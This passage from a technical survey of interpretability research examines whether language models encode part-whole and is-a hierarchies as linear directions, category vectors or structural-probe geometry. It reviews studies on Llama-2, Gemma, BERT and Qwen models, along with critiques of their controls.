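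An is-a relation cannot have exactly the same offset for every pair of words. If poodle + d = dog and beagle + d = dog, then "poodle" and "beagle" must have the same vector. Letting the offsets differ in length helps little, because poodle, beagle and dog would then have to lie on one line. The country-capital relation avoids this problem because each country normally has only one capital. For is-a, one can at most expect the offsets to share a component in a common direction.

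In *Learning Semantic Hierarchies via Word Embeddings*, Fu and colleagues (2014) found that even this common direction depends on the topic, since is-a offsets in static word vectors cluster by topic. They therefore fitted a separate matrix for each cluster to estimate a hypernym's vector from its hyponym's vector. Unlike a constant offset, a matrix can map many different vectors to the same one. The survey part of *Evaluating the Complementarity of Taxonomic Relation Extraction Methods Across Different Languages* (2018) describes a later attempt by Pocostales to use one offset, averaged over 200 is-a pairs. Pocostales concluded that a simple average could not easily capture the diversity of the relation.

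The problem extends beyond hypernymy. Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes*, found that the offsets between related words were closer to perpendicular than to parallel. They got better results with a boundary that separates a relation's target words from all other words.

### The test on a language model

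Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) applied the leave-one-out test to the unembedding vectors of Llama-2-7B in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. A shared direction in these vectors would directly affect the model's output because, by the softmax formula, the log-odds that the next word is "wheel" rather than "car" equal h · (wheel − car), where h is the final activation. If every part-whole offset were a positive multiple of one vector d, the sign of h · d would determine whether the model favored the part or the whole in every pair.

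However, a model's output probabilities do not determine the angles between its unembedding vectors. Stretching the whole space in some direction and shrinking the activations to match changes the angles but leaves every output probability the same. Park and colleagues therefore measured angles in a way that amounts to whitening the vectors first, that is, rescaling the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in all directions. This is meant to make concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, perpendicular to each other.

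"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" compared word pairs for 27 concepts with 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the concepts, including male → female and country → capital, the real pairs were clearly better aligned with a single direction. The exception was thing → part, with pairs such as bus–seats. It had only 13 pairs, because both words had to be single tokens, but male → female passed with 11, so the small sample does not by itself explain the failure. None of the 27 concepts was an is-a relation.

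### A larger study of part-whole pairs

Proietti and Lenci repeated the test with far more data and also examined the models' answers. They took part-whole pairs from a 2005 study by McRae and colleagues, in which 725 people listed properties of everyday things, and from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts. The study yielded 424 wholes and 998 parts, and ConceptNet yielded 576 wholes and 1,026 parts, many of them more technical. They tested Llama-2-7B, its chat version and GPT-4, which all date from 2023, so the models' answers are a poor guide to what current models know.

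The first set of tests prompted the models to answer questions such as "Is the wheel a part of the car?" and to judge the matching statements true or false. Since every original pair was true, a model could score 100% by always saying yes. Proietti and Lenci therefore swapped the words in each pair that a model got right, and credited it with knowing the pair only if it also rejected "the car is a part of the wheel". On ConceptNet, GPT-4 passed for 69% of pairs when answering questions and 66% when judging statements. The Llama models did much worse.

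Both chat models were much better at listing parts than at judging them. A manual check found that 92.9% of the parts listed by the chat version of Llama were correct after cleaning, as were 97.5% of a sample of GPT-4's. When GPT-4 judged the parts it had listed, it passed the two-way test for only 81% with questions and 75% with statements, and Llama failed the test for most of its own.

Another test compared the probabilities that the Llama models assigned to a sentence and its swapped version. The correct version was more probable about 75% of the time. For pairs of unrelated objects, such as zebra and table, neither order was consistently more probable. This test doesn't depend on the models' ability to follow instructions, but it does not show that they match parts to the right wholes. "Wheel" may simply fit better before "is a part of" than "car" does, whatever the other word is. A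 comparison with mismatched pairs, such as wheel and bird, could have settled this.

### One direction for all pairs, or one for each class

For the vector test, Proietti and Lenci used both the input embeddings (the starting vectors) and the unembedding vectors of the two Llama models. They whitened the vectors and combined the pieces of words that the tokenizer had split, which let them test 1,742 pairs from the two sources and 3,249 that the chat model had generated. The ranges cover both models and both kinds of vector:

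| Pairs | Average alignment | Above zero | Above the highest random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae and ConceptNet | 7.6–10.7 | 69–73% | 10–14% |
| Generated by Llama | 12.4–23.3 | 80–81% | 20–28% |

Random pairs averaged 0, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The part-whole pairs are well above random on average, but more than a quarter of those from McRae and ConceptNet point the wrong way.

The alignment is also weak compared with the length of the offsets. Whitened vectors with 4,096 dimensions are typically about √4,096 = 64 long, and the offset between two unrelated ones is about 90 long. If part-whole offsets are similarly long, an alignment of 9 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.1, where 1 would mean parallel and 0 perpendicular.

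Proietti and Lenci then computed a separate direction for each of four classes of wholes. The table gives the average alignment of each class's pairs with each direction, for the chat model's unembedding vectors:

| Pairs | Vehicle direction | Mammal direction | Building direction | Bird direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 33 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Mammals | −2 | 34 | 4 | 9 |
| Buildings | −1 | 4 | 32 | −2 |
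| Birds | −2 | 8 | 3 | 44 |

Each class aligns well with its own direction and hardly at all with most of the others. The direction for vehicle parts, for example, does not work for bird parts. Mammals and birds overlap slightly, perhaps because they share parts such as tails and legs.

These figures help explain an apparent contradiction in the paper. The abstract says "we proved the linear organization of the part-whole concept" ("proved" may be a slip for "probed"), whereas the list of findings calls the concept "only partially recoverable" and says that the vectors do not seem to encode a general part-whole relation. The more cautious wording in the findings is the better summary, because separate class directions could produce the pooled result without a general one. Suppose there were 16 equally large classes, each with an average offset of length 36 and all perpendicular to each other.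 Their average would have length 36/√16 = 9, and each class would have an average alignment of 9 with it. The corresponding measured value is 8.6.

### Repeated words in the class test

Even the class directions may be weaker than they look, because the pairs within a class share words. The 51 vehicle pairs have only seven different wholes, so when wheel–car is left out, the average still includes several other offsets that subtract the same vector for "car".

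By a rough calculation, the repeated wholes alone would produce an average alignment of about 20 with the leave-one-out method, or 26 without it, compared with the measured value of 33. This calculation assumes that all the words in the vehicle pairs are unrelated, so that their whitened vectors are perpendicular and have length 64. It also assumes that each whole appears equally often and that no part appears twice.

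For mammals, buildings and birds, the same calculation gives lower values, between 9 and 14 with leave-one-out. But it ignores repeated parts, which are probably common among birds, since most have wings, beaks and feathers. Repeated words contribute little to comparisons between classes, so some of the contrast in the table comes from lexical overlap. A fairer test would compute the vehicle direction from some vehicles and parts and apply it to pairs that share no words with them.

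Like other linear methods, the offset test has the slot problem. A shared direction would show that part words differ consistently from whole words, but not that the model links each part to its own whole. A comparison with random words from the vocabulary does not reveal this problem.

### Why there may be no general part-of direction

One possible reason is that "part of" covers several relations. Proietti and Lenci suggest this may explain the failure in Park and colleagues' test, whose 13 pairs mixed different kinds of part-whole relation. They did not test this explanation, since they grouped their own pairs by the topic of the whole, not by the kind of relation. The available evidence suggests that it is not the main reason. The McRae pairs were all external components of things, and the four classes consist largely of physical objects and their components, yet their directions differ.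 BATS tests substances, members and components separately, and accuracy was 5% or lower for each, although on a much harsher test.

Another possibility is that a part word such as "leg" can belong to many wholes. In the input embeddings and unembedding vectors, "leg" has the same vector whether the leg is a table's or a dog's, so the offsets leg − table and leg − dog can't be equal unless "table" and "dog" have the same vector. But sharing a word also makes the offsets more similar. If the three vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the two offsets have a cosine of 0.5, far higher than the 0.1 estimated for the pooled pairs. Shared parts therefore rule out a constant offset but don't explain why the directions differ so much between classes. Neither study isolated this effect. Comparing activations of "leg" in sentences about tables and about dogs would isolate it, and would also show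 whether a common direction appears in the middle layers, which neither study examined.

The third explanation is that an offset carries topic as well as the relation. Subtracting "car" from "wheel" removes only what the two vectors share, so any vehicle topic left over can differ from the bird topic left in wing − bird. Proietti and Lenci tested only this explanation directly. Their comparison of classes supports it, though the problem of repeated words applies to that comparison. The explanation also fits the topic clusters that Fu and colleagues found for is-a pairs.

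A model can represent a relation without a common offset. Cao and colleagues' bilinear probe recovered some part-whole information for new words from Llama's activations. For place containment, such as Tokyo in Japan, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) uses a separate direction for each containing place.

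## Category vectors in the output vocabulary

An offset needs two words, but a category such as "animal" has no natural partner as "king" has "queen". In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) instead gave each category its own vector. They compared the vector for a parent category, such as animal, with that for a child, such as mammal, and concluded that the child's vector equals the parent's plus a vector perpendicular to the parent's. Critics soon obtained the same geometry from lists of nonsense, and only part of the evidence holds up against their objection.

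### A shared space for activations and unembedding vectors

Because output probabilities do not fix the angles between unembedding vectors, Park and colleagues transform both these vectors and the final activations before they measure anything. Let γ(y) be the unembedding vector of token y, and λ(x) the final activation for text x. Then

g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀)

ℓ(x) = A⁻ᵀ λ(x)

Here A is an invertible matrix, A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of its inverse, and γ₀ is a new origin. The product ℓ(x) · g(y) equals λ(x) · γ(y) − λ(x) · γ₀. The second term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and the model's predictions do not change.

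The choice of A decides which vectors count as perpendicular. Ideally, concepts that can vary independently would be perpendicular, and Park and colleagues call the way of measuring angles that achieves this the causal inner product. The right matrix is unknown, so they estimate it by whitening, as three of them had done in their 2023 paper:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

The covariance matrix Cov(γ) measures how widely the vocabulary spreads in each direction. Whitening rescales the vocabulary so that its standard deviation is 1 in every direction. If the tokens spread ten times as widely along the first coordinate as along the second, and the two are uncorrelated, whitening shrinks the first ten times as much as the second. The matching transformation stretches the first coordinate of every activation to compensate.

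### What a vector for "animal" has to do

Park and colleagues define a concept's vector by its effect on the output. Adding the animal vector to an activation must make an animal word more likely as the next token, without affecting any concept that varies independently of animal or is nested inside it. If the vector also made mammals more likely relative to birds, it would be partly a vector for mammals. The 2023 paper did not include the condition on nested concepts.

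This definition constrains a category vector's dot product with each token. Adding a vector ℓ to the activation changes the log-odds of token y₁ over token y₀ by ℓ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)). Adding the animal vector must leave the log-odds of "cat" over "robin" unchanged, so both words must have the same dot product with it. It must also raise the log-odds of "cat" over "car". The animal vector therefore has one dot product with every animal token and a lower one with every other token, and a suitable origin makes the lower one zero. In this idealized case, "cat" and "dog" are equally animals. Park and colleagues expect real models to come close to this without reaching it.

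The same result gives a length to ℓ_w, the vector for category w. The length is chosen so that the inner product of ℓ_w with a member token's vector equals the squared length of ℓ_w. Dividing the inner product by this squared length gives a membership score that should be 1 for members and 0 for all other tokens.

A made-up example in three dimensions meets all these conditions:

| Tokens | g(y) | Product with ℓ_animal = (1, 1, 1) | Product with ℓ_mammal = (3, 0, 0) |
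|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 9 |
| Birds | (0, 3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Fish | (0, 0, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| Everything else | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The squared lengths of the two vectors are 3 and 9, as required. The mammal vector minus the animal vector is (2, −1, −1), and the dot product of this difference with the animal vector is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

### The argument for orthogonality

The general argument starts from the addition, ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal. Adding it to an activation raises mammals relative to other animals (in the example, by 6 + 3 = 9) and treats all tokens within each group alike. It therefore represents the contrast between mammals and other animals. That contrast is nested inside "animal", so the animal vector must not affect it. The animal vector can then have no component along the addition:

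ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

The last step depends on the causal inner product. The definition directly guarantees that the animal vector is perpendicular to differences between animal tokens, such as g(cat) − g(robin), but the addition need not point along such differences. Suppose that mammal tokens lie at (1, 1), other animals at (1, 0) and everything else at the origin. The animal vector must then be (1, 0) and the mammal vector (0, 1). The addition is (−1, 1), and its dot product with the animal vector is −1, so the two are not perpendicular. An experiment on a real model therefore tests both whether category vectors exist and whether whitening measures angles correctly.

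It also follows that the difference between sibling vectors, such as bird − mammal, is perpendicular to the vector of their parent, animal. Successive steps down the hierarchy are also perpendicular to each other. For example, mammal − animal is perpendicular to carnivore − mammal.

A set of alternatives, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, becomes a polytope, the solid shape whose corners are the category vectors. In the example, it is a triangle with corners (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The animal vector runs from the origin to the triangle's center and meets the triangle at a right angle. Park and colleagues prove that the shape is a simplex (a triangle for three alternatives, a tetrahedron for four, and so on) if the model can assign any combination of probabilities to the alternatives. This condition rules out three corners on one line, because no movement along that line could make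 fish more likely without also changing the odds between mammals and birds.

### The test on WordNet

The main experiment used Gemma-2B, an open Google model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers. For each WordNet synset, Park and colleagues collected all the words in the synsets below it, along with their plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms. They kept synsets with at least 50 words that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun and 364 verb categories.

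They then estimated a direction for each category from its tokens:

direction of ℓ_w ∝ Cov(g_w)⁻¹ × mean(g_w)

The subscript indicates that the mean and covariance cover only the category's tokens. The mean points toward the category, and the inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which the members differ, so they get similar scores. A category with 50 tokens has too few to estimate a covariance in 2,048 dimensions, so the estimate uses a standard statistical correction. The vector is scaled so that the tokens used for the estimate score 1 on average. The plain mean also works as a category vector, but the scores of individual tokens then vary more.

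The training tokens score 1 by construction, so the evidence comes from held-out tokens. Park and colleagues fitted each vector to 70% of a category's tokens and scored the other 30%. The held-out tokens scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. Shuffling the unembedding vectors among the tokens lowered the held-out scores to about 0. Verbs gave similar results, and so did nouns in Llama-3-8B.

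However, the split probably leaves some lexical overlap. The paper does not mention keeping variants of a word together, so "dog" could be in the training set and "Dogs" in the test set. The shuffled baseline cannot detect this overlap, because shuffling also separates "dog" from "Dogs". In a rough calculation with plain means, held-out tokens from a made-up category of unrelated words would score about 0.46 if every word had four variants with a cosine of 0.4 between them. Park and colleagues describe the real scores as close to 1, so the overlap is unlikely to explain the whole result.

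*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* tests the theorem by computing the cosine between ℓ_child − ℓ_parent and ℓ_parent for every category. The cosine was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, as predicted, but not when the vectors were centered without being whitened. The paper presents this difference as support for the causal inner product, but critics drew a different conclusion from the role of whitening.

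### Nonsense categories with the same geometry

The objection first appeared in a blog post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. A longer version followed in December 2024 under the title *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. The critics ran Park and colleagues' code on other word lists. One sorted emotion words into categories such as joy, sadness and anger. Another had five "random" categories of about 100 unrelated things each, the first of which included toaster, penguin and jelly. The plots for the random categories showed the same right angles and simplices as the plots for animals. An untrained, random unembedding matrix also produced both.

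*Intricacies of Feature Geometry* explains why even meaningless categories can satisfy the theorem, using a vocabulary of six letters and six-dimensional vectors. Whitening makes the six token vectors almost perpendicular to each other, with a small deviation due to centering. The post defines a category "blegg" that contains a, b and c, and a subcategory "lant" that contains only a. It uses a + b + c as the vector for blegg, but the parent-child condition then fails because the dot product is −2 instead of 0. With the length that Park and colleagues prescribe, (a + b + c)/3, the dot product is 0 and the argument works. The three-dimensional example above has the same structure, and its arithmetic does not depend on the labels "mammal", "bird" and "fish".

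Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be perpendicular. But two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions have a cosine of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√2,048, or about 0.02. The vectors of unrelated tokens can therefore be nearly perpendicular, and whitening brings their cosines closer to 0 by removing the directions that many tokens share.

The clean clusters in the plots have a related cause. A whitened vector in Gemma is about √2,048 ≈ 45 long, so the average of 100 unrelated token vectors is about 45/√100 = 4.5 long. Each of the 100 tokens has a component of about 4.5 along this average because it contributed to it, while the components of other tokens scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The 100 tokens therefore stand out clearly from the rest of the vocabulary even though they have nothing in common. Any plot that shows the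 same tokens used to fit the vectors will have this effect, and Park and colleagues' plots of animals showed those tokens.

Simplices are even easier to obtain, since any three points not on one line form a triangle. The critics had taken their "random" words from ChatGPT, so a reader of the first post repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. These tokens also formed simplices, but they lay closer to the center than the animal tokens. The shape alone is therefore not evidence of real structure, though the difference in distance may reflect it.

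The objection also weakens an experiment that Park and colleagues present as an intervention. They added a unit-length vector for a contrast between two broad categories and computed the change in log-odds between pairs of tokens:

| Vector added | Change for the same contrast | Change for a nested contrast |
|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | mammal → reptile: −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| fluid → solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | crystal → food: 0.4 ± 1.5 |
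| scientist → contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | athlete → player: −0.2 ± 1.1 |

The figures are means and standard deviations over token pairs. The vector shifts its own contrast and leaves the nested one unchanged on average, which is consistent with the definition. But the vectors were fitted to the same tokens, so even two made-up lists of 50 unrelated tokens each would show a shift of about 9, for the same reason that the plots show clusters. Every category has at least 50 tokens, so the shift of 14.4 is probably too large to be an artifact. The shift of 5.1 could be an artifact, depending on how many tokens the two categories have.

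An arbitrary unit vector would change the log-odds of two random tokens by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.4. Given the standard deviations for the nested contrasts, the plant → animal vector changes the log-odds of individual mammal–reptile pairs about as much as an unrelated vector would. A change of 1.2 multiplies the odds by more than three. These changes depend only on the unembedding vectors and are the same for any input text, so the experiment did not involve running the model.

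### The reply and the new controls

Kiho Park, the paper's first author, replied under the first post. He agreed that the original experiments had lacked baselines and pointed to a new version of the paper that included them. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 has three sets of results for the cosine between ℓ_child − ℓ_parent and ℓ_parent:

| Vectors | All tokens | Separate 70% samples |
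|---|---|---|
| Original | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Original, with a random category as parent | far from 0 | far from 0 |
| Shuffled among the tokens | close to 0 | about −0.2 |

The random parents rule out the simplest version of the objection, that everything is perpendicular in high dimensions. If the child's vector c and the parent's vector p are unrelated, they are nearly perpendicular, but c − p is not perpendicular to p. The dot product of c − p with p is about −‖p‖², which gives a cosine of −0.71 when c and p are equally long. For the cosine to be 0, the component of c in the direction of p must equal the length of p.

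Shuffled vectors can meet that condition even though their hierarchy is meaningless. Park and colleagues give the example of a child category {dog, sandwich, running} inside a parent category {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}. Suppose the six token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and each category's vector is the average of its tokens. The product of child and parent is 3 × 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/6, and the parent's squared length is 6 × 1/36 = 1/6. Because these are equal, the addition (child minus parent) is perpendicular to the parent. Under these assumptions, it is enough that the parent's average includes all the child's tokens. This is the blegg argument again, and Park and colleagues derive it in an appendix.

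They broke this inclusion by estimating each category's vector from its own random 70% of tokens, so that the parent's sample lacked some of the child's tokens. With shuffled vectors, the cosine moved to about −0.2. This is consistent with the expected values for unrelated tokens and plain averages, which are −0.24 if the child has half as many tokens as the parent and −0.19 if it has a third as many. With the original vectors, the cosine stayed close to 0. Random deviations are typically 0.02, so the gap between the original and shuffled results is far too large to be noise.

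This control answers the objection for the parent-child theorem, though *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* does not discuss the control. The orthogonality is largely the same finding as the held-out scores, not a new geometric law. If a category's vector is close to the average of its tokens, the cosine is 0 exactly when the child's tokens have an average score of 1 on the parent's vector. Tokens in the parent's sample score 1 by construction. Tokens left out of that sample do so only if the vector generalizes to animals it was not fitted to, and the held-out scores had already shown that it does. The possible overlap between "dog" and "Dogs" affects both results.

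The similarity between sibling categories is separate evidence, unaffected by the critics' nonsense lists. Park and colleagues found that the vectors for categories close together in WordNet, such as mammal and bird, have clearly positive cosines. After shuffling, sibling vectors were nearly perpendicular, and only categories that shared tokens remained similar. Set inclusion cannot produce the similarity between mammal and bird because they have few tokens in common, and high dimensionality cannot produce it either.

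The positive cosine similarity between the mammal and bird vectors fits the exact theorem less well than Park and colleagues suggest. They predict it from the animal component that the two vectors share. But in the three-dimensional example, the mammal and bird vectors are perpendicular, because the shared component contributes 3 to their dot product and the components added to it contribute −3. A positive cosine means roughly that bird tokens get a positive score on the mammal vector, where the theorem requires 0. Gemma's vectors reflect degrees of closeness in the hierarchy rather than the all-or-nothing membership in the definition. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also treats the hierarchical geometry as real but not dependent on exactly perpendicular concept directions.

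### Joy and sadness

Park and colleagues' definition requires every word that is not a sadness word to score 0 on the sadness vector, whether it is an opposite such as "bliss" or an unrelated word such as "toaster". Words for joy did score around 0 in the critics' plots, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* argues that they should score below 0. The contrast between joy and sadness is a different vector, ℓ_joy − ℓ_sadness.

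Park computed a joy vector from the critics' word lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness. The cosine is positive, as it is for mammals and birds, because joy and sadness are both emotions and a text about feelings can make both more likely. The cosine between sadness and sadness − joy was 0.68, so the parent-child condition fails for this pair, as it should for two siblings. The critics were still worried about steering, because if opposites are nearly perpendicular, subtracting the sadness vector makes sad words less likely but does not make a text joyful.

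### What the design leaves out

The method works only for words that are single tokens, so it cannot test whether a model places Babe Ruth among baseball players, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* points out. The minimum of 50 tokens per category also removes most specific categories. Only 15 categories remain under "animal", including bird, carnivore and odd-toed ungulate, but not dog. The experiment therefore tests relations between broad categories and provides little evidence about more specific ones, such as the relation between poodle and dog.

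Each token also has one unembedding vector for all its senses. Park and colleagues assigned a word to every category in which it has a sense, so "dog" counts as a mammal and, because it can mean a frankfurter, as a food. They had to pick one parent for each category with several, and they merged a parent with its child when the parent had only one child.

This framework does not cover part-whole relations, because it defines a child category as a subset of its parent's tokens, and the parts of a car are not a subset of cars.

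The last limit is that the definition of a category vector and the whitening apply only at the final layer, because the definition refers to output probabilities and the whitening uses the unembedding matrix. Park and colleagues call the geometry of the internal layers an important open question.

### Comparing probe directions in hidden layers

In hidden layers, one can train a probe for each concept and compare the probes' weight vectors. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) does this for the six concerns of Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The theory sorts the first three into an "individualizing" group, which protects individuals, and the last three into a "binding" group, which holds communities together. If the model's representations follow this two-branch hierarchy,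 weight vectors should be more similar within a branch than across branches.

The main models were OLMo-2 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, two open 16-layer models from the research institute Ai2. For each of six moral concerns, Reblitz-Richardson used 40 sentence pairs, each matching a moral sentence with a similar neutral one, and trained a linear probe on 32 of the pairs at every layer. The average cosine between the six weight vectors was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts treated in the same way. The six directions thus share a component that the non-moral concepts do not, much as the vectors for mammal and bird share one, although Reblitz-Richardson notes that this component could reflect emotional content in general.

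The two branches did not appear. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which belong to different branches. But six concerns can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10, and the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. Each probe also had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences, which can make its direction noisy even when its accuracy is high. A moral theory with six categories has too few to detect a hierarchy this way, while WordNet has hundreds.

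## Probes that read depth and distance

A structural probe is designed to recover a whole concept tree at once, whereas classifiers and category vectors test one pair or one category at a time. From a model's activations, the probe predicts how many steps separate two concepts and how many steps each concept lies below the root. Such probes find some of WordNet's structure, but accurate predictions of depth or distance are only limited evidence about is-a relations.

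### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, developed the method for grammar, where the tree connects the words of a single sentence. The probe learns a matrix B that turns each activation h into a new vector Bh, so that

distance between i and j ≈ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

depth of i ≈ ‖Bhᵢ‖²

Training adjusts B to bring these predictions close to the true numbers, usually with one matrix for distance and another for depth. Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT, but not for their baselines.

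Take a small hierarchy with animal at the root, mammal below it, and dog and cat below mammal. In this made-up model, activations have four numbers, and B halves the first three and drops the last:

| Concept | h | Bh | Squared length of Bh | True depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | (0, 0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| mammal | (2, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| dog | (2, 2, 0, 4) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
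| cat | (2, 0, 2, −3) | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The squared distances also match the number of steps between concepts in the hierarchy. Dog minus cat is (0, 1, −1), which has a squared length of 2, and the path from dog to cat through mammal has two steps. Dog minus mammal is (0, 1, 0), which has a squared length of 1, and the path between them has one step.

Squared distances are necessary because ordinary distances cannot fit even this tree. Dog, cat and animal are each one step from mammal and two steps from each other, so mammal would have to be the midpoint of all three lines connecting them, which is impossible. Squared distances can fit the tree if each step has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. An exact fit for a tree with n nodes takes n − 1 dimensions, so a probe with a few hundred dimensions can only approximate a hierarchy as large as WordNet.

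### WordNet depth and distance in BERT

*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) applied the method to is-a relations. It used the large version of BERT, which has 24 layers and activations of 1,024 numbers, and replaced B with a rotation followed by a separate scaling of each coordinate. This form can produce the same lengths as B, because any matrix amounts to a rotation, a scaling and a second rotation, and the second rotation does not change lengths. Coordinates with a scale near zero contribute almost nothing to those lengths, so counting the others shows how many dimensions the probe needs.

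| Target | Correlation with true values | Dimensions used | With a strong penalty on dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet depth | 0.88 | 19 | 0.84 with 10 |
| WordNet distance | 0.81 | 263 | 0.74 with 52 |
| Depth in random trees | 0.13 | 259 | 0.01 with 1 |
| Distance in random trees | 0.22 | 399 | 0.16 with 13 |

Roughly twenty dimensions are enough for depth but not for distance, although Cao and colleagues summarize the result as showing that they are enough for both. WordNet structure was clearest around layers 6 to 8 and grammatical structure around layers 16 to 18. When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained the probes for both kinds of structure together on layer 16, the two kinds had no dimensions in common.

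The correlations are high, but a probe could score well on depth just by telling nouns from verbs. The data mixed the two, and WordNet's verb hierarchies are much shallower than its noun hierarchy. If half the words were verbs and every verb were shallower than every noun, a probe that separated nouns from verbs but otherwise ranked the words at random would reach a correlation of about 0.75.

The random trees are also a weaker control than they seem. They apparently differed between sentences, so a word's random depth would have changed each time and memorizing it would not have helped the probe. In WordNet, "dog" has the same depth in every sentence, so a probe can learn that depth in training and reuse it in the test. A fairer control would give each word one fixed random depth, just as Hewitt and Liang gave each word a fixed random part of speech.

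Because the words in each pair came from the same sentence, the result may also not hold for words from different texts. Cao and colleagues add that Limisiewicz and Mareček do not explain how they treated words with several senses. Limisiewicz and Mareček looked up each word by its dictionary form and part of speech, which does not identify its sense.

### A hierarchy in the prompt

One way to rule out memorized words is to use a hierarchy the model has never seen. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt with a drawing of a small binary tree with shuffled numbers on its nodes. The model had to list the nodes on the shortest path from one node to another, or along a route through three nodes. It could not have learned from training that node 5 lies above node 2 in this particular tree, so it had to work out the hierarchy from the prompt. A model could be good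 at this and still be poor at relations learned in training, such as that between poodle and dog, so the experiment is not evidence about WordNet.

The six models came from the Qwen family. Three were reasoning models, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 to work through a problem before answering, and three were older chat models. The main dataset had 1,000 tasks on trees with three or seven nodes. At each layer, Dawes and colleagues took the activations of the node numbers in the model's final answer and reduced them to the ten directions in which they varied most. Within these, they fitted a distance probe with two to five dimensions and a single linear direction for depth. The table gives the results for the best layer, with five dimensions for distance:

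| Model | Correct paths | Mean squared error, distance | Correlation, depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 1.5B | 22.7% | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| Reasoning, 7B | 70.5% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning, 14B | 88.5% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Chat, 1.8B | 2.5% | 1.30 | 0.21 |
| Chat, 7B | 7.1% | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| Chat, 14B | 17.9% | 1.25 | 0.34 |

For comparison, always guessing the average distance would give an error of 1.16 if all pairs of nodes in a seven-node tree were equally common. The pairs in the experiment were distributed differently, but the distance probes for the chat models probably found little information about distance. Distances were much easier to read in the two larger reasoning models, where the probe did better on tasks the model had solved correctly.

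However, the probe may have been reading only each node's position in the answer, rather than the tree. On a shortest path, the number of tree steps between two nodes equals the difference between their positions, so the first and third nodes are always two steps apart. A probe that read only position would get these distances right. It would do worse on wrong answers, where positions no longer match the tree, and it would need few dimensions. In the 14B reasoning model, two dimensions did almost as well as five (0.41 against 0.40). Routes through three nodes break the match when the path doubles back, but only for nodes on different legs of the route. The baseline in *H-Probes* shuffles the true nodes, which also destroys the match, so it cannot show whether the probe read the tree or only the positions.

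### Removing the subspace

Dawes and colleagues also tested whether the models used these directions. They removed the activations' components along the five distance dimensions and the depth direction, then had the model redo the tasks it had originally got right. In the 14B reasoning model, accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the six directions along which activations varied most over the whole chain of thought. It fell slightly more when they removed the six main directions of the node activations.

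So the model's output does depend on something in this subspace. But the probe could use only the ten directions in which the node activations vary most, and removing six of those removes much of what distinguishes one node from another. The model might fail because it can no longer tell the nodes apart, even if the subspace contains no tree. With 50 directions instead of ten, the probe's predictions improved but the removal had less effect on the model's output, so the information the probe can read overlaps only partly with what the model relies on.

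The probes transferred unevenly to other tasks. On trees with three or four levels below the root, the distance probe still worked well for the 14B reasoning model, while the depth probe's correlation fell to between 0.2 and 0.3. Dawes and colleagues suggest that distance depends only on how two nodes relate, whereas depth needs a fixed reference to the root. A distance probe that read places in the list would also transfer well, since the match between places and steps holds in trees of any size.

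The experimenters also tested a more natural hierarchy, using GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Another language model judged which earlier steps each step of a solution depended on, and the experimenters trained new probes on the resulting graphs. The best correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth in the 14B reasoning model, and 0.26 and 0.52 in the chat model. Later steps tend to be deeper in these graphs, so position in the text could account for part of the depth score. Removing the distance subspace lowered the reasoning model's accuracy on previously solved problems by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for removing random directions. In the chat model, the drops were 33.8 and 6.2 points. The experimenters attribute the larger effect in the chat model to a more fragile computation, not to a clearer hierarchy.

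Removing the combined subspace left overall accuracy unchanged at 40% on questions about common ancestors from HiBench, a set of hierarchical reasoning tasks. Some answers changed from correct to wrong, and others from wrong to correct.

### WordNet distances during training

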